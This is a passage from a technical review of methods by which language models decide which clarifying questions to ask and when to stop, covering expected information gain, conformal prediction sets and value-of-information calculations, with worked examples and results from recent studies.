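In some problems, rules define every possible hypothesis. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the game Battleship in which a player finds ships hidden on an 8 × 8 grid by shooting at squares or asking yes-or-no questions. The system keeps a weighted sample of boards that obey the rules and match the squares revealed so far. A language model proposes questions and translates each into a short Python program. Running that program on a board gives the answer for that board, so the system doesn't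 need the model to answer the question.

The system assumes that any reply is wrong with probability ε. After a reply, it multiplies the weight of each board that fits by 1 − ε and the weight of each other board by ε, then rescales the weights. No board's weight drops to zero because of one reply. If a share p of the weighted boards would produce a "yes", the question's value is

EIG = H_b(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H_b(ε)

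where H_b(q) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability q. When ε is 0.1 and p is 0.5, this gives 0.53 bits, the same as for the question about strong swimmers. Since ε is the same for every question, the best question is always the one with the most even split.

With this method, the small model Llama-4-Scout won 82% of its games against human players, up from 8% on its own. Its win rate against GPT-5 rose from 0% to 67%, at about 1% of GPT-5's cost. Without the method, 18.5% of Llama-4-Scout's questions brought no information, and the calculation almost eliminated these. Part of the increase in wins came from using the sampled boards to decide where to shoot and when to stop asking. The same model's success rate rose by 42 percentage points in the game Guess Who?, where players identify a character by asking about appearance.

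Translating questions into code also helps models answer them. Grand and colleagues tested 15 models on 931 questions from human games, and average accuracy rose by 14.7 points when the models wrote code with reasoning. Some questions are hard to translate, such as whether a ship is "near the center", because someone has to decide what counts as near.

A missing hypothesis is only a small problem in Battleship, because even if the exact board is absent from the sample, similar boards still show where the ships are likely to be. We can't assume the same for diagnosis, since nobody can write a program that generates every possible illness from a set of rules.

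### Learning from past cases

A system can also do without explicit hypotheses. Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, reason that a teacher who had seen a student's answers to a huge number of questions could predict the next answer about as well as anyone could. Uncertainty about the student is then uncertainty about answers the teacher has not yet seen. Their method replaces θ in the EIG formula with the answers to a set of target questions.

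The system uses Llama-3.1-8B, trained on past sequences of questions and replies to predict each reply from the earlier ones. Training shuffled the order of the questions so that the model would learn not to depend on it. To score a question, the system simulates a reply, adds it to the prompt and measures how much the uncertainty about the target answers falls. It also adds the real reply to the prompt, and the trained model updates its predictions.

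The tests used opinion polls, school mathematics and a version of Twenty Questions with 800 objects. In each trial, the system could choose from 20 questions and had to predict the answers to five others. After four questions, the trained model was 59.9% accurate on the polls and 67.8% on mathematics, compared with 40.9% and 60.1% for the untrained model with random questions. The trained model's confidence also stayed close to its accuracy as the replies came in.

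The model had to be trained for EIG to help. In Twenty Questions, Wang and colleagues compared questions chosen by EIG with random ones, looking at unusual answers that fewer than 30% of the objects shared. EIG greatly improved the trained model's accuracy on these answers, but lowered the untrained model's by almost 15% relative to random questions. The formula was the same for both models, so poor probabilities can make questions chosen by EIG worse than random ones.

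Here the equivalent of a missing hypothesis is a person unlike anyone in the training data. Wang and colleagues split each dataset at random, so the test cases were new to the model but came from the same population as the training cases. The results do not show how the model would do with students from another country or with a question nobody had asked before.

### Do trained question-askers transfer to new tasks?

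Training a model to ask good questions would be more useful if the skill carried over to other tasks. The evidence so far is mixed, and mostly discouraging when the new task is very different from the training task.

Hartmann and colleagues trained their two Qwen2.5 models on 1,000 Twenty Questions targets in 20 categories and calculated the EIG reward from hypotheses each model sampled itself. On animals and plants, which were not among the training categories, the smaller model's success rate more than doubled. The larger model's rose by only 4.2 and 1.8 percentage points.

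They then tested both models on MediQ, in which a simulated doctor questions a patient before answering a multiple-choice question:

| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after | Overconfidence before | Overconfidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.7% | 47.6% | 36.1% | 33.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 54.1% | 54.2% | 20.7% | 22.2% |

Overconfidence here means how often the model committed to a wrong answer. The smaller model improved slightly and the larger one did not, so learning to identify animals barely helped with diagnosis.

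Li and colleagues also tested whether training a model to imitate a Bayesian program on some tasks helped it on others. The three tasks were the logic circuits, the word game and film recommendation, in which a hypothesis was a set of weights on eight film attributes. They trained the model on two tasks and tested it on the third, in all three combinations. The model solved the tasks it had trained on, but allowing for chance, it did no better on the third than the untrained model. In one combination, training made it worse on the third task.

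Other research is more positive. Li and colleagues cite Qiu and colleagues (2025), whose models learned to imitate a Bayesian program's predictions and then did well in new recommendation and shopping tasks, but did not have to choose the questions. Hartmann and colleagues cite Auzina and colleagues (2026), who rewarded a model for each increase in its probability for the correct answer and reported that the training carried over to customer service. A developer would still need to test a trained questioner on the task it will be used for.

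Adding the program's written beliefs to the training helped little for the circuits but much more for the films. The untrained model recommended the user's favourite unseen film 3% of the time. Training on the program's questions alone raised this to 8.5%, and adding its written beliefs raised it to 34.5%, compared with 41% for the program itself.

### When the truth is missing

One remedy is to add a hypothesis that stands for everything else. In the eight-disease example, the system could give "something else" a probability of 20% and each listed disease 10%. If it expects unlisted diseases to produce a "yes" half the time, then after three questions the remaining listed disease has a probability of 80% instead of 100%.

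A fourth question is now worth asking. Suppose the remaining disease always causes a rash, and half of the unlisted cases have one too. Asking about the rash then has an EIG of 0.27 bits, instead of zero without the extra hypothesis. A "no" would rule out the remaining disease and leave only "something else". A "yes" would raise the probability of the remaining disease to 89%, and two more replies of the same kind would raise it to 97%.

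None of the methods described above reserves probability for an unlisted hypothesis in this way. It would require two estimates that are hard to make. If the list omits the truth 40% of the time instead of 20%, the three extra replies justify a probability of 92%, not 97%. And if 90% of the unlisted cases would also give each of those replies, they justify only 85%. Labelled past cases can show how often the list omits the truth. The Good–Turing estimate can't, because it gives the chance that the model's next answer will be new, not the chance that the right answer is missing. Even with good estimates, "something else" doesn't name the disease. (A conformal set drawn from a fixed list of labels can't name it either.)

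Sampling a new list can add the right disease if an earlier list omitted it. If each list independently had a 20% chance of omitting the right disease, two lists would both omit it only 4% of the time. But lists from the same model are not independent. If the model would never list the right disease in 15% of cases, no number of lists can bring the omission rate below 15%. Later lists can also draw on new replies, which may lead the model to include a disease it had left out.

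A system can also check for replies that fit none of its hypotheses, as BED-LLM does when its filter leaves too few hypotheses. But this check is less likely to work when the questions are good. Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible patterns of replies, and in the example each pattern fits exactly one listed disease, so a patient with an unlisted disease will always appear to have one of the eight.

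To notice the mistake, the system has to ask a question whose answer it thinks it already knows, but such a question has no value in a calculation that leaves out "something else" as a hypothesis. In Twenty Questions, the answerer reveals a wrong guess by saying "no", but a doctor may never learn that a diagnosis was wrong.

Allowing for wrong replies makes detection harder still, because the system can treat a contradiction as the answerer's mistake. It can check whether it is assuming too many mistakes. If replies are wrong 10% of the time, the true hypothesis will conflict with four or more of ten replies only about 1% of the time. So if even the best hypothesis on the list conflicts with four, the true one is probably missing.

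A model that keeps its own list may miss even obvious contradictions. In about 2% of their word games, the models Li and colleagues trained mistakenly removed the secret word from their written list, then repeated one wrong guess until they ran out of attempts. The program they had learned from never made that mistake, so their training contained no example of how to recover.

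## Can conformal prediction replace the model's own probabilities?

Even a complete list of hypotheses is of limited use if the model gives them the wrong probabilities. Conformal prediction corrects for this by comparing the model's probabilities with past cases whose answers are known. It produces a set of answers instead of a single one. On average, the set contains the right answer at a rate the developer chooses, such as 90%, which is called the coverage.

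### Building a set

The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs a fixed list of possible answers, or labels, and some labelled cases that played no part in training the model. Suppose a developer has 100 finished guessing games and wants 90% coverage. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each finished game, record the probability the model gave to the correct animal. This is the game's score.
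2. Sort the 100 scores and take the tenth lowest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.12.
3. In a new game, keep every animal to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.12.

If the model gives the penguin 70%, the puffin 15%, the ostrich 10% and the emu 5%, the set contains the penguin and the puffin.

If the new game comes from the same population as the old ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 101 places around the 100 old scores: below the lowest, between two neighbours, or above the highest. Ten of these places are below the threshold, so the set omits the correct animal in 10 cases out of 101, and the coverage is 90.1%.

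This argument holds even if the model's probabilities are wrong. An overconfident model often gives the correct animal a low score, which lowers the threshold and makes the sets larger. But conformal prediction still uses the probabilities to decide which labels to keep. In *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction*, Correia, Massoli and colleagues (2024) point out that a set containing every label always has valid coverage. If the model's probabilities are poor, the sets will still be valid but may be too large to be useful.

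### What coverage does not promise

Coverage is an average, so it does not show that the set is right in any particular case. If 80% of games are easy and their sets always contain the right animal, the sets for the hard games can be wrong half the time and coverage will still be 90%.

This matters for a system that answers as soon as its set contains only one animal. Suppose half of all sets contain one animal, which is correct 82% of the time, while the larger sets include the correct animal 98% of the time. Coverage is then 90%, but only 82% of the system's answers are correct.

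The new cases must also resemble the labelled ones. A threshold based on a clinic's summer patients may give lower coverage in the flu season. Even without such a change, coverage varies with which labelled cases the developer happened to collect. With 100 cases and a 90% target, the standard deviation is about three percentage points.

### Robots that ask for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system that used conformal sets and multiple choice to decide when a robot should ask a person for help. A language model wrote four possible next actions, and the system added a fifth option, "an option not listed here". Each option had a letter, and the system used the model's probabilities for the five letters to build a conformal set. If the set contained one option, the robot carried it out. Otherwise, it asked a person to choose from the set.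 If someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and the counter has a metal bowl and a plastic one, the set should include both.

In a test with a kitchen robot and a target of 85%, the system asked for help in 67% of cases and chose a correct plan 87% of the time, compared with 62% when it never asked. A simpler rule, which added options until their total probability passed a cutoff, had to ask in 81% of cases to do equally well. Ren and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5, which was strongly biased towards the letters D and E. Its worse probabilities made the system ask in 86% of cases, but it still chose a correct plan 87% of the time.

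The guarantee assumes that the person always answers correctly. It also covers only the plan, not its execution, and the kitchen robot completed just 76% of its tasks. The team collected 400 labelled cases and adjusted the threshold so that 99% of such collections would reach the target, to make the guarantee less dependent on the choice of cases.

For tasks with several steps, they scored each sequence by the probability of its least probable correct step. This extends the guarantee to the whole task, even though each step depends on the ones before it.

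### Choosing a question by set size

The robot's system decides whether to ask, but its question is always which of the listed options the person wants. *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* (Chan, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal sets to choose the question as well. Its method, C-IP, picks the question expected to leave the smallest set of hypotheses after the reply.

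C-IP first computes a separate threshold for each conversation length, from one to twenty questions. For each length, it creates 100 labelled conversations by choosing an animal and asking random questions about it. If there is no fixed list of questions, the model writes them. C-IP records the probability the model gives the correct animal in each conversation and uses these probabilities to compute the threshold. The thresholds should rise with length, because the model should become more confident in the correct animal as it gets more replies.

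During a game, C-IP evaluates each candidate question as follows:

1. It draws four animals and simulates a reply for each.
2. It adds each simulated reply to the conversation and gets the model's probability for every animal on the list.
3. It counts the animals above the threshold for that length and averages the counts.

C-IP then asks the question with the smallest average. In theory, it should stop once every question would leave a single animal. This rarely happens, so it stops when the questions' scores are nearly the same. Scores can be similar because there is nothing left to learn or because all the questions are equally useful, so this rule could stop a game too early.

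The coverage guarantee applies to random conversations of a given length, not to the conversation the system is having. Nobody could collect labelled cases for every possible conversation, since a list of 85 questions gives 614,125 sequences of three. C-IP also doesn't ask its questions at random, so its coverage in real games may differ from the target. Chan and colleagues present the method as a way to estimate uncertainty and leave controlling errors to later work.

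### From set size to entropy

The justification for using set size is a bound that Correia and colleagues proved. Let α be the allowed rate of misses, L the number of labels, S the average set size and n the number of labelled cases. The average entropy over the labels, calculated from the true probabilities, is at most

h(α) + α log₂ L − (1 − α′) log₂(1 − α) + (1 − α′) log₂ S

where α′ = α − 1/(n + 1), and h(α) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability α. The first two terms allow for misses. It takes up to h(α) bits to know whether the set contains the right label, and if it doesn't, the right label could be almost any of the others.

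For 20 labels, 90% coverage and 100 labelled cases, the first three terms are 0.47, 0.43 and 0.14 bits, for a total of 1.04. An average set of four labels adds 1.82 bits, which gives a bound of 2.86. Even if every set contained only one label, the bound would still be 1.04 bits, so a rule that stopped when the bound fell below half a bit would never stop. If the average set has more than 12 labels, the bound exceeds log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits, the highest entropy that 20 labels can have, so it provides no information.

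Higher coverage tightens the bound for one-label sets, to 0.14 bits at 99%. But with 100 labelled cases, the threshold at 99% coverage is the lowest score, and the sets will usually be larger.

The bound also grows with the number of labels. For one-label sets at 90% coverage, it is about 2.6 bits with a million labels, and it is infinite if the number of labels is unlimited. C-IP also needs a short list because it has to get a probability for every label. In its animal game, it used the probability of each name's first token, which worked because no two of the 20 names began with the same token.

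The first three terms are the same for every question, so C-IP chooses the question with the smallest average set. That question doesn't always have the highest expected information gain (EIG). Suppose 16 animals are equally likely and each set contains every animal that is still possible. A yes-or-no question that splits them evenly has an EIG of 1 bit and leaves 8 animals. "Is it a penguin, a dolphin, an eagle, a horse or none of these?" has an EIG of 1.31 bits, but it leaves one animal a quarter of the time and 12 otherwise, or 9.25 on average, so C-IP would choose the even split. With a tighter version of the bound, which averages the logarithms of the set sizes, C-IP would choose the question with the higher EIG.

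In *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain*, Zhang and Bates (2026) explain the difference more generally. For each possible threshold, they define a loss that combines the size of a set with a penalty for missing the right label. The information at that threshold is how much a reply reduces the lowest possible loss. They prove that the average of this information over all thresholds from 0 to 1 equals the EIG. The reduction in set size mainly reflects thresholds close to the calibrated one.

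Their experiments selected features for classifying data, not questions in a conversation. On CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 categories, selecting features by set size produced sets averaging 12.7 labels, compared with 13.8 when selecting by EIG. Some advantage is expected, since selecting by set size aims directly for small sets. It also gave slightly higher accuracy on CIFAR-100 (46.6% against 45.8%) but lower accuracy on an artificial dataset (75.0% against 76.7%), so neither measure is better for every purpose.

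### Results with twenty animals

Chan and colleagues tested C-IP with Llama-3.1-8B in a game with 20 known animals. These are the success rates when the model wrote its own questions and the target coverage was 90%:

| Method | Yes-or-no replies | Free-text replies |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the model's own probabilities | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| C-IP | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts | 0.57 | Not applicable |

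C-IP had a higher success rate than raw entropy with both kinds of reply, but the results varied considerably over the five runs. With yes-or-no replies, the difference was 0.06 and the standard deviation of C-IP's success rate was 0.11, so the difference could easily be chance. With free-text replies, the difference was 0.18, and the standard deviation was 0.18 for raw entropy and 0.05 for C-IP. Uncertainty of Thoughts, which looks several questions ahead, did best with yes-or-no replies.

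Allowing free-text replies raised the success rate by 0.34 for raw entropy and 0.46 for C-IP, a larger improvement than using set sizes gave. The model probably used detailed replies better than it used a list of yes-or-no answers. The limit of one bit per yes-or-no reply doesn't explain the improvement, since five good questions are enough to identify one of 20 animals and C-IP's yes-or-no games averaged about 12 questions.

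C-IP handled free-text replies without difficulty because it only had to simulate them and then measure uncertainty over the 20 animals named in the prompt, not the entropy of the replies. The hypotheses were limited to those 20 animals, so the 0.83 is not evidence that the method works when the hypotheses are open-ended.

Set sizes also tracked progress better than raw entropy. As the game went on, raw entropy stayed about the same, while C-IP's bound fell. When the questions came from the list of 85 and the replies were free text, C-IP needed an average of 8.9 questions and had a success rate of 0.83, compared with 13.8 questions and 0.71 for raw entropy.

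With Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3-small, C-IP beat raw entropy when the questions came from the list, but when these models wrote their own questions, it did no better than prompting them for the next one. Chan and colleagues trace this to the labelled conversations. The models often guessed the animal within a few turns, so many of the longer conversations already contained an exchange such as "Is it a dolphin?" and "yes". The correct animal then had a probability close to 1, so the threshold also rose almost to 1. In a game where the animal was still unknown, a threshold that high could exclude every animal on the list. The labelled conversations therefore need to resemble games in which the animal is still unknown.

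### Results with medical questions

The team also used MediQ's simulated patient interviews, which end with a choice among four answers. They turned each fact in a patient's record into a question, so every available question had an answer, whereas a real doctor has no such list. They tested three specialties separately and used a third of the cases in each to set the thresholds.

In internal medicine and paediatrics, C-IP met its 80% coverage target and was more accurate than raw entropy after every question. In neurology, its coverage fell short of a 70% target, and it was only about as accurate as raw entropy. Chan and colleagues attribute the shortfall to having only 36 labelled cases. At a 70% target, coverage has a standard deviation of about seven percentage points from one set of 36 cases to the next. The team drew 200 cases from the 36 with repetition, but this added no new patients.

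The entropy bound contributes little in this test. Four equally likely answers have an entropy of 2 bits, and with 36 labelled cases and 70% coverage, the bound is 1.86 bits even if every set contains a single answer. In internal medicine it is about 1.38 bits. The better results there suggest that set size is useful for ranking questions, but they do not depend on a tight bound on the remaining uncertainty.

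### Guarantees for stopping

*Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (Zhou and Nguyen, 2026) addresses stopping more directly by dividing the allowed error rate among the turns of a conversation. If the total is 10%, for example, a system might allow 4% for stopping after the first turn and 3% for each of the next two. The total then stays within 10% even though the system chooses when to stop. In tests on systems that look up information to answer questions, the method reached the target coverage with fewer turns.

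*Conf-Gen* (2026) sets a threshold for when a chatbot may stop asking clarifying questions, so that in at least a chosen share of conversations it should stop only once the user's request is clear. The threshold comes from human conversations in which the request becomes fully clear only at the last turn, so the right stopping point is known. Such labels are harder to collect when nobody can tell from a conversation whether the user's meaning is clear. A chatbot that always asks as many questions as possible would also satisfy the guarantee, so evaluations also need to count unnecessary questions.

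### When the right answer was never sampled

Free-form questions usually have no complete list of possible answers, so the system has to build its prediction set from answers it has sampled, and the right one may not be among them. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier sampling-based methods assumed the samples included a right answer. Without this assumption, coverage can't exceed the share of questions for which the model produces a right answer.

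In *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) estimate this limit before setting a threshold. Suppose a model gives ten answers to each of 399 labelled questions, and all ten are wrong for 120 of the questions. The lowest achievable risk is then about 30%, so no set built from ten samples can guarantee more than about 70% coverage. A developer who wants 90% has to take more samples, use a better model or let the system abstain.

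Filtering the sampled answers adds to the risk that the final set contains no right answer. *MiRD* (2026) separates the chance that no right answer was sampled from the chance that the filter removes all the right answers that were. If no right answer is sampled in 30% of cases, and the filter removes all the right answers in 5% of the remaining cases, the final set contains no right answer in 33.5% of cases.

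In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues handle unseen answers by adding a label for "everything else". This label plays the same role as the "something else" hypothesis in the example with eight diseases, but their method, CPQ, uses labelled questions to decide when to include it. CPQ also decides how many answers to sample for each question.

CPQ continues sampling as long as another sample should substantially reduce the probability of the unseen answers. If an unseen answer has probability p, the next sample has a chance p of finding it, which would reduce the unseen probability by p. The answer has a chance (1 − p)ᵗ of still being unseen after t samples, so the expected reduction is the sum of p²(1 − p)ᵗ over all answers. The expected number of answers seen exactly twice is about t²/2 times this sum. CPQ therefore estimates the reduction as

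2 × (number of answers seen exactly twice) / t²

In the earlier sample of ten birds, only the ostrich appeared twice. The estimated reduction is 2/100, so an eleventh guess should lower the unseen probability from 30% to about 28%. The estimate is unreliable for very small samples. If the first three answers are all different, none has appeared twice and the estimated reduction is zero, although nearly all the probability may still be unseen.

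CPQ builds its set by adding the sampled answers with the highest estimated probabilities first and "everything else" last. If the samples miss the right answer on too many labelled questions to reach the target coverage, CPQ keeps all the sampled answers and adds "everything else" for the questions where the estimated unseen probability is highest.

A set containing "everything else" always counts as covering the right answer, so a method that added it to every set would have perfect coverage and be useless. Noorani and colleagues therefore measured how often it appeared at a given coverage. They compared CPQ with two earlier methods, to which they added the same label:

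| Questions | Target coverage | CPQ | Earlier methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 95% | 16% | 70% and 61% |
| Geometric shapes | 60% | 7% | 40% and 38% |
| Dates | 70% | 25% | 32% and 51% |

All the methods used the same average number of samples. CPQ's sets were more informative, although the results for mathematics varied widely between random splits of the data.

Factual questions are harder because more samples may not help a model that lacks the fact. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, sampled 50 answers to each of 2,104 questions, ten for each of five clarified versions of the question. For Qwen3-8B on SimpleQA, at least one sampled answer matched the correct one for only 36.7% of the test questions. Coverage was therefore limited to 36.7%, against a target of 90%, even when the prediction sets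 included every sampled answer. Across all the questions, the share with a match was only slightly higher for larger models, at 66.0% for Qwen3-32B compared with 61.1% for Qwen3-8B.

Azizi trained a small classifier to predict from the question alone whether the samples would include a right answer. Coverage averaged 74% on the questions it selected and 65% on all questions. The classifier's mistakes again limit coverage. If the samples include no right answer for 20% of the selected questions, coverage on those it selected can't exceed 80%.

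A system can still reach 90% coverage if it may abstain and an abstention counts as correct whenever the right answer is missing. Azizi compared several rules for this, all of which exceeded the target:

| Rule for abstaining | Abstained | Abstentions where the right answer was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on labelled questions | 46% | 57% |
| Good–Turing estimate of unseen answers | 88% | 37% |
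| CPQ's rule for building sets | 85% | 38% |

The Good–Turing estimate had an AUROC of 0.55 for detecting that the right answer was missing, compared with 0.78 for the trained detector. It estimates the chance of a new answer, which differs from the chance that the right one is missing. CPQ uses the same estimate, which probably helps explain why it abstained much more often here than it added "everything else" on school mathematics, where the model could usually work out the answer.

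## When is an imperfect estimate good enough to ask, act or stop?

A conformal set shows which answers remain plausible, but not whether narrowing them down is worth another question. That depends on what the system will do with the reply. Expected information gain (EIG) doesn't reflect that use, because it weights every bit equally. The value of information measures how much a reply is expected to improve the decision.

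### What a reply is worth

Suppose action a earns U(θ,a) points if hypothesis θ is true. With the current probabilities p(θ), the best action should earn, on average,

V = maxₐ Σ p(θ) U(θ,a)

A reply changes the probabilities and may change which action is best. If V is the expected value of the best action, a question's value is the average of V over its possible replies, weighted by their probabilities, minus V now. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to language models. The model subtracts the cost of asking from each question's value, asks the question with the highest result if that result is above zero, and otherwise acts.

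A question with a high EIG can have no value for a decision. Suppose a patient's cold could come from any of 16 equally common viruses, and the treatment for all of them is rest. A test that identifies the virus has an EIG of 4 bits but no value, because the treatment is the same whatever the result. "Are you allergic to penicillin?" has an EIG of just 0.29 bits if 5% of patients are allergic, but it can change the treatment. Suppose penicillin scores 10 points for patients who tolerate it and −100 for those who don't, while another antibiotic scores 8 for everyone. A doctor who can't ask should choose the other antibiotic, because penicillin averages 4.5 points. A doctor who asks first averages 9.9, so the question is worth 1.9 points.

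Under Bayes' rule, the value of a question is never negative. The average belief after a reply equals the belief before it, so any fixed action has the same expected points before and after. Choosing the best action for each reply does at least as well. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. They also show that EIG is the special case of the value of information in which the reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the truth. Under that reward, every bit of information raises the expected score, whereas most bits would not raise the doctor's expected points.

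### How large an error matters

Suppose the right action earns 10 points, the wrong one earns 0, and asking a question deducts 1. A system that would be right 70% of the time earns 7 points on average by acting at once. If a question would raise its accuracy to 90%, asking first earns 9 − 1 = 8 points on average, so it should ask. But if the system estimates its current accuracy at 95%, its expected score for acting at once is 9.5. Even a question certain to reveal the right action would bring that to only 10 − 1 = 9, so the system will never ask.

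A smaller error in the estimate would have done no harm. The question removes two-thirds of the mistakes, taking them from 30% to 10%. If the decision takes this into account and the model estimates its chance of being right as p, the expected gain from asking is 10 × ⅔ × (1 − p) points. This is more than the 1 point deducted for asking as long as p is below 85%. An estimate of 84% therefore leads to the same decision as the correct 70%, while an estimate of 86% makes the model skip the question and lose an average of one point per case. Underconfidence can also lose points, since a model that is right 95% of the time but estimates 70% will ask and earn an average of 8.8 points instead of 9.5.

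The cutoff rises with the stakes. If the right action earns 100 points, the same question is worth asking unless the model's chance of choosing that action is above 98.5%. The model that is 95% confident will now ask, as it should. But a model that is 99% confident when its true chance is 97% will not ask, even though it should. Few models have estimates accurate to two percentage points.

People appear to weigh the same quantities. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) explains clarifying questions by expected regret, or how much someone stands to lose by acting now rather than with complete information. In the first experiment, 125 people chose replies in scenes such as a customer asking a bartender "What drinks do you have?" The bartender can list everything, name only one kind of drink, or ask what the customer likes. If a wrong guess takes away one point and the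 effort of giving the full list takes away δ points, the expected regret is either δ or the chance of guessing wrong, whichever is smaller. A short list takes little effort, so expected regret is low and uncertainty should matter little. Participants did ask more when they were uncertain, but only when the list was long. In a second experiment, people were also more inclined to ask when a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door, though this effect was smaller than that of uncertainty.

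### Deciding from a list

Dong and colleagues tested their rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks: identifying one of 100 animals, diagnosing one of 15 diseases, choosing a flight for a user whose earlier choices the model had seen, and shopping from a request with some details removed. The system had a list of hypotheses and asked yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. The model stated a probability for each hypothesis, and did so again after each simulated reply. They compared the rule with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide, and stopping once the model's stated confidence passed a threshold.

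A correct animal guess earned 1 point and a correct diagnosis earned 10, and the main score combined ten animal games with one diagnosis. When each question deducted 0.01 points, GPT-4.1 scored 14.1 with the value calculation and 11.5 with the best confidence threshold. Always asking the maximum number of questions scored 14.4, which is unsurprising with such a small penalty. When each question deducted 0.05 points, the value calculation scored highest, with 9.1, while always asking ten questions scored 8.3. The gains were smaller in shopping, where never asking scored slightly higher than the value calculation at the 0.05 penalty (0.54 against 0.52).

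For Gemini, the team tried five costs and tuned the baselines separately for each:

| Cost per question | Value of information | Best baseline | What the best baseline does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | Stops at 90% confidence |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | Stops at 90% confidence |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | Always asks five questions |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | Stops at 50% confidence |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | Never asks |

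The value calculation adapted to the cost of asking without any tuning, which no single baseline did, but it lost at the two highest costs. At 0.20 it kept asking questions that cost more than they gained, so it must have overestimated the value of the replies. The margins are also uncertain. In a second set of results for the same model at a cost of 0.05, the score was 4.05 against 3.79.

Some of the method's error likely comes from using one set of prompts to estimate the probability of each reply and another to estimate the beliefs after that reply. The two sets of estimates may not fit a single joint distribution, an inconsistency that Choudhury and colleagues warn about for EIG.

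Two of the conversations show how the stakes affect the decision to stop. In a diagnosis, the model was 90% confident of irritable bowel syndrome after nine questions, so the confidence rule stopped there, with the wrong answer. By the value calculation, another question was worth 0.70 points, far more than the 0.05-point penalty for asking it, and by the thirteenth question the model had changed its diagnosis to constipation. In an animal game, the model was only 55% confident after eight questions, but another question was worth just 0.05 points. The value rule stopped there and the model correctly guessed an alpaca, while the confidence rule continued to the seventeenth question.

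### Deciding without a list

Nobody can list everything a user might mean by a request. REVOIR, a system by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, has the model write five possible intents in free text and score from 0 to 10 how well each fits the conversation. It rescales the scores and uses them as probabilities. For each of five candidate questions, the system simulates one free-text reply per intent, revises the intents and their scores, drafts a new answer, and has the model grade that answer against the intents. It asks a question only if the expected grade, minus a penalty for the exchange, is higher than the grade for answering now. The system doesn't need to calculate the entropy of the replies.

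The study includes a direct test of value against information, because one baseline is the same system with EIG in place of the grade. Another baseline asks until the entropy over the intents falls below a threshold tuned on separate questions. The task was to answer ambiguous questions for a simulated user, and a language model scored the final answers from 0 to 1. In one version the first answer was final, and in the other the user could correct it. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with each method at its most accurate setting:

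| Method | Questions, answer final | Score | Questions and corrections, user can correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.6 | 0.569 |
| EIG | 5.3 | 0.540 | 6.9 | 0.577 |
| Entropy threshold | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| Model decides after reasoning | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| Never asks | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |

The methods that ask questions get similar scores. The automatic scoring agreed with people in only 41 of the 57 comparisons where they preferred one answer, so a difference of 0.01 means little. The methods differ much more in how often they interrupt the user, especially when the user can correct a wrong answer. REVOIR accounts for the chance of a correction, so it can answer sooner and let the user object. The entropy threshold doesn't account for corrections, and the system using it asked about ten questions before the conversation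 ended.

With some reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's direct answers scored higher than any method that asked questions, because they covered several interpretations at once. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, the model named actors from five versions. The scoring did not penalise long answers like this, so a clarifying question could add little. A user listening to the answer on a phone might value the question more.

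REVOIR also planned cooking tasks in a simulated kitchen for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With Llama-3.1-70B and example users in the prompt, it satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about six points better than an assistant that always asked. The kitchen test had no EIG version, so it doesn't show whether the advantage came from calculating value or from how REVOIR tracks preferences.

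### Asking without a calculation

A simpler system asks whenever a single score is high enough, without listing hypotheses or simulating replies. Low confidence can mean that a task is hard or that the request is vague, and only a vague request calls for a question to the user. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, therefore had five models give two scores at each step, one for their confidence in the next action and one, from 0 to 1, for how incomplete the request was. The agent had to ask for clarification when the incompleteness score reached 0.5. Half of the shopping and household tasks lacked a detail, such as a product's colour or the object to move.

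On the household tasks, the separate rating had an average F1 score of 0.68 for detecting incomplete requests, compared with 0.39 for agents that stated only their confidence and 0.50 for agents that also saw their earlier confidence. On the shopping tasks, the scores were 0.46, 0.18 and 0.21. These improvements are large, but the baselines are weak. Half of the requests were incomplete, so an agent that asked every time would have an F1 score of about 0.67. It would ask needlessly in the other half, though, so 50% of its decisions would be right, compared with 68% for the separate rating on the household tasks and 49% on the shopping tasks. Stating the extra numbers may also have distracted the agents, whose average success across all the tasks fell from 28.6% to 27.0%.

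Training can teach a model when to ask. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of customer-service agents in a simulated shop and airline. The users' goals and replies were free text. The reward for each question was the increase in the model's average log probability per token for the text of the user's true goal. That goal must therefore be known during training, but not when the trained model is used.

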